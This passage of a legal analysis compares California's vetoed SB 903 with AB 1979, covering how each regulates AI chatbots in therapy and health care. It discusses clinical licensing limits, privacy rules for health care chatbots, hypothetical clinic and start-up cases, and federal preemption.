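Bihorac asked what happens when a clinician's judgment requires resisting a system that the institution has bought and encourages everyone to use. Another bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding such software, but Newsom vetoed it on the same day. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. AB 1979 does not prohibit retaliation. A therapist whose manager punishes her for overriding the software could still argue that the clinic has failed to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgment.

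The second, stricter rule bars a facility, clinic or medical office from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders. The older licensing acts might not cover software, but AB 1979 regulates the clinic's use of it, so the clinic can't avoid the rule by arguing that a chatbot is not a person.

AB 1979 does not define "independently" or list the reserved functions, so a board would have to find those functions in the licensing acts. Diagnosing and treating depression are clearly among them. Triage is less certain, since a clinic might argue that its unlicensed intake staff already sort new patients under a written protocol. Detecting emotions is probably not reserved, because a person does not need a licence to notice that a caller is crying. SB 903 named both triage and emotion detection, so the boards would not have had to decide whether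 the licensing acts covered them.

A related rule bars these organisations from using AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. For example, a clinic could not have an unlicensed "coach" treat patients by reading out a chatbot's suggestions. SB 903 had no separate rule on this. AB 1979 allows trainees to use AI as part of a supervised course or training programme.

The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders. The exemption is oddly drafted because it covers only "automated decision systems", which the law defines as tools whose output assists or replaces human discretion. A reminder hardly fits that definition. The mismatch has little practical effect, since sending a reminder has never required a licence.

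(GovBuddy's own summary of AB 1979 also credits it with requiring disclaimers on patient messages that AI writes. That rule comes from the 2024 law AB 3030, and AB 1979's official digest mentions it only as existing law.)

### The two texts side by side

| Subject | SB 903 (vetoed) | AB 1979 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of care | Psychotherapy and screening for it | All health care |
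| Who has to follow the clinical rules | Anyone using AI in connection with psychotherapy or screening | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices |
| AI's clinical work | Five listed acts need a licensed professional's review and approval | AI may not independently do work that the law reserves for licence holders |
| FDA-cleared tools | Can talk to clients as a therapist would without review | No exception |
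| Advertising a companion chatbot as therapy | Banned | No rule |
| Recording or transcribing sessions with AI | Needs the client's consent | No rule |
| Health data | Has to comply with existing privacy law | Medical privacy law extends to "health care chatbots" |
| Injunctions | Available to boards for any breach | Available to boards only if the breach amounts to unlicensed practice |

AB 1979 covers a broader range of care than SB 903, but its clinical rules bind a narrower group of providers. It takes its definitions of medical offices from AB 3030, so it probably has the same gap for therapists in private practice. For example, SB 903 would have applied to two family therapists who share an office and let AI diagnose their clients without review, but AB 1979 probably doesn't.

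AB 1979 could be stricter than SB 903 on tools that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared, because it has no exception for them. If a cleared chatbot treated depression by itself, a clinic that used it might break the rule on independent clinical work, though the clinic could argue that the prescribing doctor was still in charge.

AB 1979 is weaker on enforcement. The state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over breaches by physicians. Any appropriate licensing board can seek an injunction, but only to the extent that the breach amounts to practising a health profession without a licence. The board must therefore again show that someone practised without a licence, which is part of the problem the rule on clinics had avoided. The clinical rules carry no fine of their own and give patients no right to sue.

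### A clinic that leaves therapy to a chatbot

Suppose the woman in Fresno goes to a clinic in February 2027. A psychologist diagnoses her with depression and assigns her 12 weeks of treatment by a chatbot. Nobody reads the conversations or sees her again until the 12 weeks are over.

The clinic has very likely broken AB 1979, because treating depression requires a licence and the chatbot is doing it alone. The clinic could reply that the chatbot did not act independently, since its psychologist chose the chatbot and remained responsible for the patient. That defence would be weak if the psychologist never looked at what the chatbot was doing.

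The defence is much stronger if the psychologist sees her every fortnight and the chatbot only takes her through exercises the psychologist selected, because a court might well decide that the chatbot was assisting with treatment. SB 903 would still have required review and approval of what the chatbot told her if it was generative AI without FDA clearance. AB 1979 therefore gives clinics more freedom to use chatbots between sessions. Technology companies and the Board of Behavioral Sciences had both worried about losing that freedom.

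The two texts differ more on intake. SB 903 would have prohibited the clinic's software from putting her on the ordinary waiting list without anyone's approval. Under AB 1979, the clinic probably complies if a professional can see and change the list. The clinic may also have a duty under SB 503, which Newsom signed the same day. Bihorac describes SB 503 as requiring developers and deployers of AI to identify and reduce certain risks of biased results, and requiring deployers to keep monitoring for them. Such monitoring might reveal, for example, that intake software kept rating one group's depression as less urgent.

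Neither AB 1979 nor SB 503, as Bihorac describes it, would require the clinic to ask permission before using AI to transcribe her sessions. The older law on recording confidential conversations still applies, but it allows weaker forms of consent than SB 903 would have required.

### A company that sells a therapy chatbot

Suppose a start-up that employs no clinicians sells an app called "AI Therapist for Depression" directly to Californians. The app remembers its users and chats with them warmly, so it is a companion chatbot.

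AB 1979's clinical rules do not apply to the start-up, because it is not a health facility, clinic or medical office. The app can diagnose users and plan their treatment without anyone's approval, unless a court decides the older licensing acts forbid it. SB 903 would have banned the app's name and almost certainly have required a licensed professional to approve the diagnoses and plans.

The start-up does have to follow AB 1979's privacy rule. The law amends the CMIA, the state's medical privacy law, to cover "health care chatbots". These are generative AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies, are marketed as supporting health services, and use information about a person's health or wellness to do so. A business counts as a "provider of health care" under the CMIA if it offers one to help people manage their health information, or to diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition.

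AB 1979 expressly limits the start-up's status as a provider to the CMIA, so a licensing board could not use that status to argue that the start-up needs a licence. The start-up must keep a user's diagnosis confidential, but AB 1979 does not require anyone to check that the diagnosis is right.

The privacy rule in AB 1979 also adds less for therapy apps than it seems to, because the CMIA already covered any app or website that collects information about users' mental health disorders, markets itself as facilitating mental health services and uses the information for that purpose. The start-up would probably have been covered. AB 1979 removes some doubt, but it matters more for chatbots that deal with physical health, or with wellness information that does not indicate a disorder.

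Even that last group may not get full protection. The CMIA protects "medical information", and its definition expressly includes data from mental health and reproductive health apps, but legislators did not add data from health care chatbots. The definition includes any "mental or physical condition", so it plainly covers a user's depression, but a company could argue that it doesn't cover her account of a quarrel with her sister.

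AB 1979 probably changes nothing for the chatbot the woman used at home. Its maker sold it as a companion and made no health claims, so it is not a health care chatbot, regardless of what it told her about her depression.

If Newsom had signed both bills, this reliance on marketing could have left some users with less privacy protection. SB 903's advertising ban would have encouraged companies to stop calling their chatbots therapists. A company that went further and dropped every mention of health might also have escaped AB 1979's privacy rule, even if its users' conversations stayed the same. Companies that kept advertising "support for your mental health" would probably have stayed under the rule.

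### Prospects for another bill

The Legislature did not override the veto. It has 60 calendar days to consider a veto, not counting joint recesses, according to the California State Assembly's record of unfinished business (2024). Regardless of how the recess is counted, its chance to override ended with the two-year session on 30 November 2026. CalMatters' page on SB 903 still listed the veto as awaiting consideration on 4 December, but only because nobody had taken further action.

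Supporters would therefore need to introduce a new bill and take it through both houses again. Neither Padilla nor the sponsors are known to have announced one by early December, but that means little because the new Legislature does not meet until 7 December. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

It would also go to a different governor. Newsom leaves office in January, and CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026) reported that he planned to work with legislative leaders until then to help prevent a full policy reset under his successor. He vetoed AB 1064, on children's chatbots, in 2025 and later signed SB 1119, but he won't be in office to sign a follow-up to SB 903.

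A new bill could leave the regulation of clinics to AB 1979 and cover only companies that sell therapy chatbots to the public. That would avoid the screening rule that Newsom criticised and should resolve most of the hospitals' and doctors' complaints, which were largely about clinical tools. Technology companies might oppose it more strongly, because it would be aimed mainly at them. The narrower bill would also drop SB 903's protection for patients whose clinics use software to decide how long they can wait, which was one of the National Union of Healthcare Workers' top concerns.

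### Federal pressure on state AI laws

At the end of September, while Newsom was considering the bills, WilmerHale described "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance." Much of that tension is between the states and the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for federal legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

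An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law by statute, or a court would have to strike it down. Under the order, the proposed legislation should not override state laws on child safety. That exception would help California defend SB 1119, but not a bill about adults who use therapy chatbots.

California's best argument for such a bill would be that states have long decided who may practise a health profession. AB 1979 fits that argument well because its main rule protects work that state law already reserves for licence holders. An advertising ban like SB 903's would be harder to defend as a licensing law, since it would apply only to AI and would bar a company from calling its chatbot a therapist even if nobody could mistake it for a licensed therapist.
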